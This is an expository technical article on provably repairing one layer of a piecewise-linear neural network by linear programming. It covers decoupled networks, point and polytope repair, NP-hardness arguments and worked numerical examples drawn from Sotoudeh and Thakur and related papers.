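# Repairing one layer of a piecewise-linear neural network by linear programming

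## What is being repaired, and why is it hard to change even one layer?

Provable repair means changing the weights of a trained neural network so that a mathematical proof guarantees the new network meets a stated requirement. The requirement covers either a finite list of inputs, such as photographs that an image classifier mislabels, or every input in some region, such as a range of situations in which an aircraft collision-avoidance network must not output a certain turn. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) posed the problem under that name and solved a version of it by changing a single layer using linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Changing only one layer makes the problem easier, but part of it is still hard, and most later ideas in the field are ways to avoid that part.

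### Networks, activation patterns and linear regions

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) uses "ReLU network" only for networks whose layers all use either ReLU or the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and appears mostly in the output layer.

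On any given input, each ReLU unit is either on (its incoming sum is positive and passes through) or off (it outputs zero). The input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU acts as either the identity or multiplication by zero, so the network computes a single affine function, a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. All the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which is a polytope (a shape with flat faces). The network is called piecewise-linear because finitely many such regions cover the whole input space. The same holds for any other activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

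The running example of Sotoudeh and Thakur is small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, one output y and three hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(−x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x)
- h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)

For positive x, h₁ is off and the output is y = −h₂ + h₃. Between 0 and 1, only h₂ is on, so y = −x. Above 1, both h₂ and h₃ are on, so y = −x + (x − 1) = −1. Between −1 and 2, the network therefore has three linear regions, which meet at 0 and 1.

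### What a repair specification can require

A repair specification pairs each input x it covers with a matrix A and a vector b. The repaired network N must satisfy A·N(x) ≤ b, where each row gives one linear inequality on the outputs. Point repair covers a finite set of inputs, while polytope repair covers every input in one or more bounded convex polytopes. For the toy network, Sotoudeh and Thakur require an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The constraint at 0.5 takes two rows, y ≤ −0.8 and −y ≤ 1. The unrepaired network outputs −0.5 and −1 at these inputs, so it violates both constraints.

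Most practical requirements concern classification, where the network has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. Class i has the highest output exactly when yⱼ − yᵢ ≤ 0 for every other class j, so A has one row for each other class. If there are three classes and class 2 is correct, the rows of A are (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and b is zero.

Those inequalities still permit a tie. Under the convention in Bollig's notes, the lowest-numbered class wins a tie, so an input that belongs to class 2 but ties with class 1 is classified as 1, even though every inequality holds. A linear program cannot express "strictly less than", so Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, require each rival to score at least a small amount μ below the right class. They use μ = 0.1 in their worked example. In matrix form, b becomes −μ in every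 row.

All rows must hold at once, so the format cannot express a requirement that accepts either of two answers. Sotoudeh and Thakur encountered such a requirement in an aircraft network and had to choose one of the two answers in advance.

### Why not simply train again?

One way to repair a network is to add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain from scratch. That can take days or weeks even for SqueezeNet, a modest-sized image classifier with 727,626 parameters, and the original data may be private or lost. The new network may also behave differently on inputs the old one handled correctly. Refaeli and Katz describe retraining in much the same way as the Davis group. Fine-tuning, which continues training on only the failing inputs, takes less computation but risks drawdown, a loss of accuracy on inputs unlike those in the specification. Gradient descent often corrects every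 listed input, but it isn't guaranteed to, and a failed run doesn't show that repair is impossible, because another learning rate might have worked. In one test by Sotoudeh and Thakur, a digit classifier was near chance accuracy after 1,000 epochs of fine-tuning.

Linear programming finds the vector z that minimises c·z among all vectors satisfying Az ≤ b. Algorithms can do this in time polynomial in the size of the problem and, unlike gradient descent, they either return an optimal answer or prove that no answer exists. In a repair problem, z would hold the changes to the weights, and the solver would minimise either the largest absolute change (the ℓ∞ norm) or the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). Absolute values are not linear, so for each change Δ one adds a variable t with −t ≤ Δ ≤ t and minimises the t's instead. The obstacle is expressing the network's outputs in linear form.

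### One weight does two jobs

Suppose the weight from x to h₃ increases from 1 to 2, so that h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1). For positive x, the network changes as follows.

| Units that are on | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ only | 0 to 1, y = −x | 0 to 0.5, y = −x |
| h₂ and h₃ | 1 to 2, y = −1 | 0.5 to 2, y = x − 1 |

The flat stretch has become a line of slope 1, and the boundary between the two regions has moved from 1 to 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur use "coupling" to mean that the same weight both sets the affine function inside a region and helps determine where the region begins.

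The difficulty appears when the input is fixed and the weight varies. At x = 0.75, with weight w into h₃, the output is −0.75 + max(0, 0.75w − 1). As w increases from 1, the output stays constant until w reaches 4/3, when h₃ switches on and the output starts to rise. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that the effect of a weight "jumps" whenever the input changes region. For ReLU, the output is continuous but its rate of change jumps. A jump in either means that no single linear expression describes the output as a function of the weight.

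With one bend, one could solve a linear program for w below 4/3 and another for w above, and keep the better answer. But each ReLU unit can bend separately on each specified input. Three hidden units and two inputs make six on-or-off choices, hence up to 64 cases. A layer of 150 units and a list of 100 inputs make 15,000 choices. Many combinations are contradictory and a good solver discards them early, but in the worst case the number of cases left grows exponentially with the number of choices.

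### Is single-layer repair really NP-hard?

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in NP. The best-understood hardness result for ReLU networks concerns verification, where the weights are fixed and the input is unknown. The problem is to decide whether any input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets given linear conditions. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP), even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

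Guy Katz and colleagues had earlier argued by guessing an input and checking it, but they did not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each activation function uses, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The real numbers are then easy to find, so the exponential time comes from searching for the right activation pattern. When the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, the question therefore takes only polynomial time.

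Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing even one layer is NP-hard, as do Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Both papers cite Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, for this claim. But Goldberger and colleagues translate repair into verification, which shows that repair is no harder than verification, not that it is as hard.

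The claim is still true, and the missing half of the argument is short. Given any verification question about a network M, we can put a new layer in front of M, with the constant 1 as its only input and one identity unit for each input of M. The weights of the new layer are then the numbers that M receives. We also carry copies of those numbers through to the output, so that the specification can impose both the input and output conditions there. A repair of the new layer at this single input exists if and only if the answer to the verification question is yes. A fast method for single-layer repair would therefore give a fast method for verification, and the repair problem is hard even with one specified input.

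### Two layers bring products, the last layer brings relief

Changing two layers at once adds another difficulty. In the running example, let u be the weight into h₃ and v the weight out of it. While h₃ is on, it contributes v(ux − 1) = uvx − v to the output. If both weights may change, uv is a product of two unknowns, so the problem is non-linear even when the activation pattern is known. Tao and colleagues point out that these quadratic terms disappear when only one layer's weights may change. The earlier layers then output known numbers and the later layers multiply by known weights, so no two unknowns are multiplied together. The only remaining source of non-linearity is whether each ReLU unit is on or off.

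Even those disappear in the output layer if it has no activation function. The layer's inputs are known numbers and no nonlinearity follows, so each output is a linear function of the layer's weights. Goldberger and colleagues show this on a toy classifier with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. On the input (3, 4), the hidden units take the values 0 and 2 and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network chooses class 2, but the goal is class 1. Only the two weights leaving the second hidden unit matter, since the other unit outputs zero. These weights are −1 and 1, so with changes w and w′ the requirement is 2(−1 + w) ≥ 2(1 + w′), or w − w′ ≥ 2. The smallest change in the ℓ∞ norm is w = 1 and w′ = −1. It makes both outputs exactly 0, which is the kind of tie the gap μ is meant to prevent.

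### Repair through a verifier

Goldberger and colleagues, at the Hebrew University, Bar-Ilan University and Facebook AI Research, set out to find the smallest change to a network that makes it satisfy a condition on finitely many inputs. For a hidden layer they swap the roles of weights and inputs. With the specified input held fixed, they build a new network whose inputs are the unknown weight changes and whose outputs are the outputs of the modified network. In the toy classifier, changing the hidden layer gives the first output as

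ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2),

and the second output as its negative. A verification tool can then answer whether some choice of the w's, each between −δ and δ, puts the first output on top. A binary search over δ closes in on the smallest change. For several specified inputs the construction makes one copy of the network per input and joins them into a single large query, which is where the exponential cost begins to tell.

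Their implementation uses Marabou, a verification engine, and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs. They tried it on two tasks. One was removing watermarks, which are secret inputs that a vendor trains a network to label oddly so that the vendor can recognise the network later. Removing a watermark means changing the network so that it no longer gives that input the odd label. The network read handwritten digits and had 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs. With the ℓ∞ norm and Gurobi, they could remove all 100 watermarks at once. With the ℓ1 norm, they stopped at five, because they thought the absolute values ruled out a linear program and used Marabou instead. Once the new label is fixed, the auxiliary-variable trick makes the ℓ1 version linear too, as Sotoudeh and Thakur note for their own programs, so the limit of five was partly due to the encoding.

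A small change in the weights can still cause a large change in the outputs. In this experiment, the original network classified 97% of test digits correctly. After the smallest ℓ∞ change that removed a single watermark, average accuracy was 87%, and after the smallest that removed five, it was 59%. The ℓ1 norm did better on average, at 94% for one watermark, but in its worst case accuracy fell to 56%. It is still reasonable to expect, as Goldberger and colleagues argue, that a small change is less likely to disturb other behaviour.

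The other task was an aircraft collision-avoidance network, one of 45 in a proposed version of a system called ACAS Xu, which broke a rule about when to advise at most a weak turn. Goldberger and colleagues repeatedly verified the rule, added any violating input to a list, and repaired the network on that list. They stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the network produced by the third repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur later described the method as repairing only three points in a few days. The count is right, but Goldberger and colleagues don't report how the time was divided between repair and verification, so the episode is better evidence of how long it takes to check a rule over a whole region than of how long it takes to repair three points. Both tasks also changed only the output layer, so neither shows how well the translation works on a hidden layer, where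 it is needed.

Refaeli and Katz extended the approach to several layers. Their tool cuts the network in two, proposes new values for the layer at the cut, and solves a single-layer problem on each side. These values are fixed while the solver runs, so no products of unknowns arise, but the tool has to search over the possible values. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 units, they ran 2,000 repairs, each of one misclassified input. The average change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and the average accuracy afterwards was about 94% for both. They repaired at most two inputs at a time.

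These tools leave the network unchanged and send the on-or-off choices to a solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead gave the network a second set of weights, so that a repair can change its outputs without changing any input's activation pattern.

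## How does a decoupled network turn point repair into a linear program?

A ReLU unit multiplies its incoming sum by a gate, which is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum and the gate are coupled because they use the same weights. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) gives them separate weights. Its gated linear unit (GaLU) outputs w·x when u·x is positive and zero otherwise. When u = w, it is an ordinary ReLU unit.

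Fiat and colleagues wanted a model of training that was easier to analyse than a ReLU network, and they did not consider repair. They choose the gate weights u at random and keep them fixed, because the gradient for u is zero and gradient descent could not train it. With the gates fixed, a network with one hidden layer is linear in its remaining weights. Its output is a weighted sum of the entries in a long list, which contains one copy of the input vector for each hidden unit, replaced with zeros if that unit's gate is closed. Finding the best weights for a convex loss is therefore a convex problem. This let Fiat and colleagues prove that roughly m/d units can memorise m random examples of dimension d, while the best ReLU result they cite requires roughly m²/d.

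Their analysis covers only one hidden layer, and the linearity fails in deeper networks, where the second layer's gates depend on the first layer's outputs and therefore on the first layer's w. Suppose a first-layer unit has an open gate and outputs wx, which then enters a second-layer unit whose gate weight and linear weight are both 1. The second unit outputs max(0, wx), which bends at w = 0 as w varies, just as in a ReLU network. Sotoudeh and Thakur accordingly describe GaLU networks as a variant of their own design in which gates and values become coupled again after every layer.

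### Two channels

Sotoudeh and Thakur keep gates and values separate at every depth by running two copies of the network, which together they call a decoupled network. One copy, the activation channel, computes exactly what the original network computes. The other, the value channel, produces the output but takes its gates from the activation channel. A repair changes only the value channel's weights.

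Let layer i have activation function σᵢ, activation weights Wᵢ and value weights Vᵢ. (A constant input of 1 supplies the biases.) Both channels start from the same input x, so a₀ = v₀ = x, and each layer then computes three things:

- cᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁, the sums that arrive at layer i of the activation channel
- aᵢ = σᵢ(cᵢ), the activation channel's output, as in any ordinary network
- vᵢ = Lᵢ(Vᵢvᵢ₋₁), the value channel's output

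The function Lᵢ is the linearization of σᵢ around cᵢ:

Lᵢ(z) = σᵢ(cᵢ) + σᵢ′(cᵢ)(z − cᵢ).

For a single unit, this is the tangent line to the activation function at the unit's input in the activation channel. For a whole layer, σᵢ′(cᵢ) is a matrix of partial derivatives. The network's output is the value vector of the last layer.

For ReLU, if c is positive, the tangent is the line L(z) = z, and the value unit passes on whatever it receives. If c is negative, the tangent is the constant 0, and the value unit outputs 0. The activation channel therefore acts as an on/off mask. Unlike a ReLU unit, a value unit can output a negative number. For example, if c = 1 and the value channel supplies −1, the output is −1.

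For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, the tangent changes gradually with c. At c = −1, tanh is about −0.762 and its slope is about 0.42, so the value unit computes −0.762 + 0.42(z + 1). This agrees with tanh at z = −1, but at z = 4 it gives about 1.34, which is outside the range of tanh.

In the running example, raising the weight w from x to h₃ past 4/3 switched h₃ on at x = 0.75. If w is a value weight, the activation channel still uses the old weight of 1, so h₃ stays off at x = 0.75 and the output is −0.75 for every w. At x = 1.5, h₃ stays on and the output is 1.5w − 2.5 for every w, even below 2/3, where an ordinary h₃ would switch off. The boundary between the two regions also stays at x = 1.

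### Copying the weights changes nothing

A repair has to start from the trained network, so some decoupled network must compute the same function. Sotoudeh and Thakur build one by using the trained weights in both channels, so Vᵢ = Wᵢ for every layer.

When both channels have the same weights, the decoupled network gives the original network's output on every input. The proof is by induction on the layers. Both channels begin with x. Suppose they hold the same numbers on entering layer i. Since the weights are the same, the value channel's incoming sums equal cᵢ, where the tangent touches the activation function. Setting z = cᵢ in the formula for Lᵢ makes the second term zero and leaves σᵢ(cᵢ), so both channels hold the same numbers on leaving layer i. The value channel's output therefore equals that of the activation channel, which is the original network.

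### Why the output is linear in one value layer

Now fix an input x and let only Vⱼ, the value weights of layer j, vary.

1. The activation channel does not use Vⱼ. All the sums cᵢ stay the same, and so do all the tangents Lᵢ.
2. The value layers before j don't use Vⱼ either, so the vector vⱼ₋₁ that enters layer j consists of known numbers.
3. Layer j multiplies these known numbers by the unknown weights and adds the results, so its incoming sums are linear in the weights. Lⱼ is affine, which preserves this.
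4. Each later layer applies a known matrix and then a known affine function, so the final output is still linear in the unknown weights.

The first step fails in an ordinary network because changing layer j can change the sums at that layer and every later one, which can change the activation pattern. "Linear" here allows a constant term, as throughout Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper. The theorem establishes linearity only in the weights, so the decoupled network, as a function of x, still bends wherever the activation pattern changes.

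If Δ is the list of changes to the weights in layer j, the theorem gives

N(x; Δ) = N(x) + JΔ,

where J is the parameter Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output and one column per weight in the layer. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one weight. For a weight from unit p to unit q, the entry is the value leaving p multiplied by the effect that q's incoming sum has on the output, through all the later layers. If q is off, the entry is zero. In a convolutional layer, which uses the same weights at many positions in an image, the entry is the sum of the effects at all those positions, so linearity holds there too.

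The equation holds for changes of any size in a decoupled network, but not in an ordinary one. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, two ReLU units receive the input (1, 2) through a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −4). The incoming sums are 5 and −5, so the outputs are 5 and 0. The Jacobian has rows (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), so the predicted outputs after a change are 5 + Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ and 0. In an ordinary network, this prediction is right only while the first sum stays positive and the second stays negative. If Δ₄ = 3, for instance, the second sum becomes 1 and the second unit outputs 1 instead of 0. In the decoupled version, the second unit stays off, so the prediction is still right.

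At Δ = 0, this Jacobian is also the derivative of the original network with respect to the same weights, because a tangent has the same slope as the curve it touches. Standard automatic differentiation software can therefore compute it. It also follows that, when only one layer changes, the decoupled network computes the first-order Taylor approximation of the original network in that layer's weights. The repaired network is this approximation, so a constraint on the approximation applies to the actual output without approximation error.

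### The algorithm, line by line

The point-repair algorithm takes a network, the layer to repair, a finite list of inputs, and a matrix A and vector b for each input.

1. Start with an empty list of constraints.
2. Make two copies of the network and use them as the two channels of a decoupled network.
3. For each specified input x, compute N(x) and the parameter Jacobian J for the chosen layer.
4. Add the constraint A(N(x) + JΔ) ≤ b to the list. N(x) is a known vector, so this is the same as (AJ)Δ ≤ b − A·N(x), which is in the standard form for a linear program.
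5. After the last input, ask a linear-programming solver for the smallest Δ that satisfies every constraint on the list.
6. If the solver proves that the constraints contradict one another, return "no repair".
7. Otherwise, add Δ to the value weights of the chosen layer and return the decoupled network.

Each entry of b − A·N(x) is the original network's slack on one requirement, and a negative entry marks a violation. If no entry is negative, Δ = 0 already satisfies every requirement. Each input has its own Jacobian, but all inputs share the same Δ, so correcting one input can make another worse. The solver therefore has to satisfy the constraints for all inputs together. It also helps to include some inputs that the network already handles correctly, because their constraints prevent the repair from making their outputs incorrect.

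Unlike gradient descent, this algorithm doesn't need a learning rate, a batch size or a stopping rule, but the user still has to choose which layer to repair and how to measure the size of Δ.

### Measuring the size of a change

The ℓ1 norm needs one auxiliary variable tᵢ for each weight, with −tᵢ ≤ Δᵢ ≤ tᵢ. Minimising the sum of these variables makes each tᵢ equal |Δᵢ| at the optimum, so the objective there equals the norm.

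The ℓ∞ norm needs only one auxiliary variable t, which bounds the absolute change in every weight. For a layer with k weights, the linear program has 2k variables under the ℓ1 norm and k + 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, with 2k extra constraints in both cases.

The choice of norm tends to affect how many weights a repair changes. The general theory of linear programming implies that, under the ℓ1 norm, some optimal repair changes at most as many weights as the specification has rows, however large the layer is. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so minimizing it tends to spread small changes over many weights. Both effects appear in the running example.

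### The running example in full

The specification requires −1 ≤ N(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N(1.5) ≤ 0. The repair changes the first layer. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x into h₁, h₂ and h₃, and let Δ₄ be the change to h₃'s original bias of −1.

At x = 0.5 only h₂ is on, and it enters the output with weight −1. The value channel gives −0.5(1 + Δ₂), or −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂. At x = 1.5 both h₂ and h₃ are on, and the output is

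−1.5(1 + Δ₂) + 1.5(1 + Δ₃) + (−1 + Δ₄) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The coefficients of the changes are the rows of the two Jacobians.

| Input | Units that are on | Original output | Jacobian, in the order Δ₁ to Δ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | h₂ | −0.5 | (0, −0.5, 0, 0) |
| 1.5 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 | (0, −1.5, 1.5, 1) |

Each output has an upper and a lower limit, which gives four inequalities:

- N(0.5) ≤ −0.8 becomes −0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.3
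- N(0.5) ≥ −1 becomes 0.5Δ₂ ≤ 0.5
- N(1.5) ≤ 0 becomes −1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1
- N(1.5) ≥ −0.2 becomes 1.5Δ₂ − 1.5Δ₃ − Δ₄ ≤ −0.8

The two negative numbers on the right, −0.3 and −0.8, belong to the two requirements that the original network breaks.

The first two inequalities put Δ₂ between 0.6 and 1. Taking Δ₂ = 0.6 moves the output at 0.5 to its limit of −0.8, but also lowers the output at 1.5 from −1 to −1.9. That output must then rise by 1.7 to reach −0.2. Each unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5 and each unit of Δ₄ by only 1, so using Δ₃ alone gives the smallest ℓ1 norm. This gives Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133, with Δ₁ = Δ₄ = 0, which is the answer Sotoudeh and Thakur report. The weights into h₂ and h₃ become 1.6 and about 2.133. At 0.5 the output is −1.6 × 0.5 = −0.8, and at 1.5 it is −2.4 + 3.2 − 1 = −0.2.

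To check that no smaller repair exists, multiply the fourth inequality by −2/3, which turns it into −Δ₂ + Δ₃ + (2/3)Δ₄ ≥ 0.533. Then add twice the requirement Δ₂ ≥ 0.6. The result is

Δ₂ + Δ₃ + (2/3)Δ₄ ≥ 1.733.

The left side is at most the sum of the absolute changes, so every repair has an ℓ1 norm of at least 1.733. The repair above has norm 0.6 + 1.133 = 1.733, so it is optimal. Solvers produce such multipliers as a by-product, which can be used to prove that the answer is optimal.

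Minimizing the ℓ∞ norm gives a different repair. The sum 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ must still reach 1.7, and the largest change is smallest when Δ₃ and Δ₄ are equal, at 1.7/2.5 = 0.68 each, with Δ₂ = 0.6. The largest change falls from 1.133 to 0.68, while the sum of the changes rises from 1.733 to 1.96. Δ₁, the change to the weight into h₁, appears in none of the constraints, so any value between −0.68 and 0.68 is equally good under the ℓ∞ norm. A solver could return a nonzero Δ₁, which would needlessly alter the network for negative x. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm forces Δ₁ to be 0, because any other value adds to the sum.

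This repair depends on the activation channel. If an ordinary network had the weights 1.6 and 2.133, the sum into h₃ at x = 0.5 would be 2.133 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.067. Because this is positive, h₃ would switch on and the output would be about −0.733, above the limit of −0.8. In the decoupled network, h₃ stays off at x = 0.5, but the two pieces of the repaired function no longer meet at x = 1.

### What Sotoudeh and Thakur prove about the algorithm

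The paper's first theorem states that the algorithm is correct and its repairs are minimal. If the algorithm returns a network, that network satisfies the specification at every listed input, and no smaller change to the chosen layer would do so. If it returns "no repair", no change to that layer works. Both results hold because, by the linearity theorem, the solver's constraints are exactly the requirements on the repaired network, and a linear-programming solver either finds an optimum or proves that there is no solution. The proof makes the usual assumption of exact arithmetic.

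Both halves apply to changes in one value layer of a decoupled network whose activation channel stays fixed, but ordinary networks can behave differently. In the running example, an ordinary network also meets the specification if the weight into h₂ is 1.6, the weight into h₃ is 2.2 and the bias is −1.1. These changes have an ℓ1 norm of 1.9, the smallest possible for an ordinary repair of that layer, so the decoupled repair is smaller here.

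In other cases, only an ordinary network has a repair. Suppose the specification required an output of 0.5 at x = 0. The original output there is 0 and h₃ is off, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero. No value of Δ changes the output, so the algorithm returns "no repair". An ordinary network could meet the specification if its bias into h₃ changed from −1 to 0.5, because that would switch h₃ on. A result of "no repair" therefore proves only that the decoupled network has no repair with its existing activation patterns.

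The second theorem is that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, assuming that computing the Jacobians does too. Sotoudeh and Thakur know of no activation function, in use or proposed, that violates this assumption. The specification contributes one constraint for each row of each matrix A, and the layer contributes one variable for each weight. The norm adds more variables. With nine classes, each image needs eight rows, so 752 images produce 6,016 constraints. A fully connected layer can have many more variables than that. For example, a layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 units has 78,400 weights.

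Single-layer repair is NP-hard in an ordinary network because it requires a search for activation patterns. The decoupled problem removes this search by fixing each pattern at its original value, so solving it by linear programming does not contradict the hardness result. However, the repaired network has a different architecture from the original.

### Changing two value layers at once

Fixing the activation pattern removes the nonlinearity of the activation functions, but changing two value layers at once still multiplies unknown weights together, such as the weights into and out of h₃. The constraints are then quadratic. With three layers, they would in general be cubic.

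Quadratic constraints of this kind are much harder to handle. With linear constraints, the midpoint between any two solutions is also a solution, and efficient solvers depend on this property. It can fail when unknowns are multiplied together. For example, (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy uv ≥ 1, but their midpoint (0, 0) does not.

Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest two approaches but test neither. The first is to solve the quadratic version directly, as a quadratically constrained quadratic program. Such programs are NP-hard in general, so this would give up the polynomial-time guarantee. The second is to apply the linear program to different layers in turn, holding the rest fixed. Each step can be solved in polynomial time, but the combined change may not be the smallest possible. If no single layer can satisfy the whole specification, the first linear program would have no solution,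 so one would have to relax some constraints at first and tighten them in later rounds.

### Why smooth activation functions are allowed

Neither proof above requires a piecewise-linear activation function. The first requires L to agree with σ at the point c, and the second requires L to be affine. The tangent at c to tanh or to the sigmoid (another S-shaped function, with outputs between 0 and 1) meets both conditions. By contrast, Goldberger and colleagues' translation of repair into verification relies on a verifier that accepts only piecewise-linear functions.

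A network with a single tanh unit illustrates such a repair. Its output is tanh(wx) with w = −1, which is −0.762 at x = 1, and the specification requires at least 0 there. If the value channel's weight changes by Δ, the decoupled output is −0.762 + 0.42Δ, so the smallest sufficient change is about 1.81. In the ordinary network, Δ = 1 would have been enough, since tanh(0) = 0. The tangent approximates tanh poorly at this distance, but the guarantee is still exact because the value channel computes the tangent itself. The decoupled unit could even meet a specification that requires an output of 1.2 at this point, with a change of about 4.67, although an ordinary tanh unit's output is always below 1.

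The activation function does not have to be differentiable. At a corner, such as ReLU at 0, any line through the corner satisfies both conditions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur always choose the constant 0. They regard the extension to non-differentiable functions as a curiosity, because networks trained by gradient descent use functions that are differentiable almost everywhere.

This freedom applies only to individual points. Every input within a linear region of a ReLU network gives the same mask, so the value channel is affine over the region. With tanh, the tangent changes whenever c does, so two neighbouring inputs generally use different tangents, and correct outputs at both don't guarantee correct outputs in between. For requirements on whole regions, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore assume that every activation function is piecewise-linear.

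## How can constraints at finitely many points guarantee a whole region?

A polytope specification covers infinitely many inputs, so the point-repair algorithm cannot list them all, and constraining a sample isn't enough. Suppose the running example must output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5, which is in range, and −1 at x = 1.5, which is too low. A point repair that constrains only these two endpoints can set Δ₂ = −0.133, which raises the output to −0.433 at x = 0.5 and to −0.8 at x = 1.5. But the output at x = 1 is then −0.867, which is too low.

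Sotoudeh and Thakur choose the points so that correct outputs there imply correct outputs throughout the polytope. This works because changes to the value channel do not move the linear regions.

### Why the regions stay in place

Across all inputs in one linear region of the original network, each activation function in the activation channel stays on one linear piece. If σ(c) = sc + t on that piece, its tangent at every c there is L(z) = sz + t. The value channel therefore uses the same tangents for every input in the region. It alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying these fixed affine functions, and a composition of affine functions is affine. So the decoupled network is affine on every linear region of the original network, whatever the value channel's weights are.

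In the running example, changing the first value layer makes the output −(1 + Δ₂)x for x between 0 and 1, and (Δ₃ − Δ₂)x + Δ₄ − 1 for x above 1. The formulas depend on the changes, but the boundary between them stays at x = 1. The theorem would hold even if a repair changed every value layer, and only the linear program limits the repair to one layer.

Point repair allows smooth activation functions, but a network that uses them has no such region. Consider a single tanh unit with activation weight 1 and value weight 2. Its output is tanh(x) + x(1 − tanh²(x)), which is 0 at x = 0, about 1.18 at x = 1 and about 1.02 at x = 3. An upper limit of 1.1 therefore holds at x = 0 and x = 3 but fails at x = 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that sound approximations of the tangents might extend polytope repair to smooth functions, but leave this to future work.

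### From the vertices to everything between them

Let P be a bounded convex polytope with vertices p₁, …, pₖ. Every x in P is a weighted average of the vertices, x = λ₁p₁ + … + λₖpₖ, where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. An affine function F preserves weighted averages, so F(x) = λ₁F(p₁) + … + λₖF(pₖ). If A·F(p) ≤ b at every vertex, then

A·F(x) = λ₁A·F(p₁) + … + λₖA·F(pₖ) ≤ (λ₁ + … + λₖ)b = b.

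Conversely, P contains its vertices, so a requirement on all of P also applies to them. An affine function therefore maps a polytope into the convex set {y : Ay ≤ b} exactly when it maps every vertex into that set.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's own proof relies on the claim that affine functions map vertices to vertices, which isn't always true. For example, x₁ + x₂ maps the unit square onto the interval from 0 to 2, but it maps the corner (1, 0) to 1, which isn't an endpoint. The averaging argument doesn't need this claim, so the theorem still holds.

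The argument requires the scores at every vertex of a region to lie in the same convex set. Suppose a rule accepts either of the first two answers out of three. At one vertex the scores are (10, 0, 9), so the first answer wins, and at another they are (0, 10, 9), so the second wins. Halfway between them the scores are (5, 5, 9), and the forbidden third answer wins. This matters for Sotoudeh and Thakur's aircraft network, where the rule allowed either of two advisories. At each vertex, they chose whichever advisory scored higher in the original network. The vertex argument therefore proves the rule only for regions where they chose the same advisory at every vertex.

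### The algorithm's loops

The polytope-repair algorithm converts a polytope specification into a point specification as follows.

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For each polytope P in the specification, compute the linear regions of the original network inside P.
3. For each of these regions, compute the vertices.
4. For each vertex, add an entry to the list that contains the vertex, the region's activation pattern, and the matrix A and vector b that belong to P.
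5. Run point repair on the list.

The key points are the vertices of the network's linear regions. The algorithm computes these regions only once, before it changes any weight. This would not work in an ordinary network, because a repair could move the region boundaries and create vertices that the linear program did not constrain.

The repaired network meets the polytope specification if and only if it meets the point specification on the key points, so the guarantees of point repair also apply to polytope repair. The running time is polynomial in the size of the specification and the number of key points, but the number of key points can be exponential in the size of the network.

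### A vertex on a boundary needs one constraint per region

Most key points lie where two or more regions meet, and the network usually has no derivative there. At x = 1 in the running example, the activation channel's sum into h₃ is zero. By the usual convention, software that computes a Jacobian at this point treats h₃ as off, which is correct for the region to the left of 1 but wrong for the one to the right.

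Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore list such a vertex once for each region it belongs to. For each copy, they compute the Jacobian using the activation pattern of that region's interior. The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 overlaps two regions, so it has four key points.

| Key point | Region | Units that are on | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | h₂ | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | h₂ | −1 − Δ₂ |
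| 1 | 1 to 1.5 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

The output for the right-hand copy of x = 1 is −1(1 + Δ₂) + 1(1 + Δ₃) + (−1 + Δ₄). All four outputs must lie between −0.8 and −0.4.

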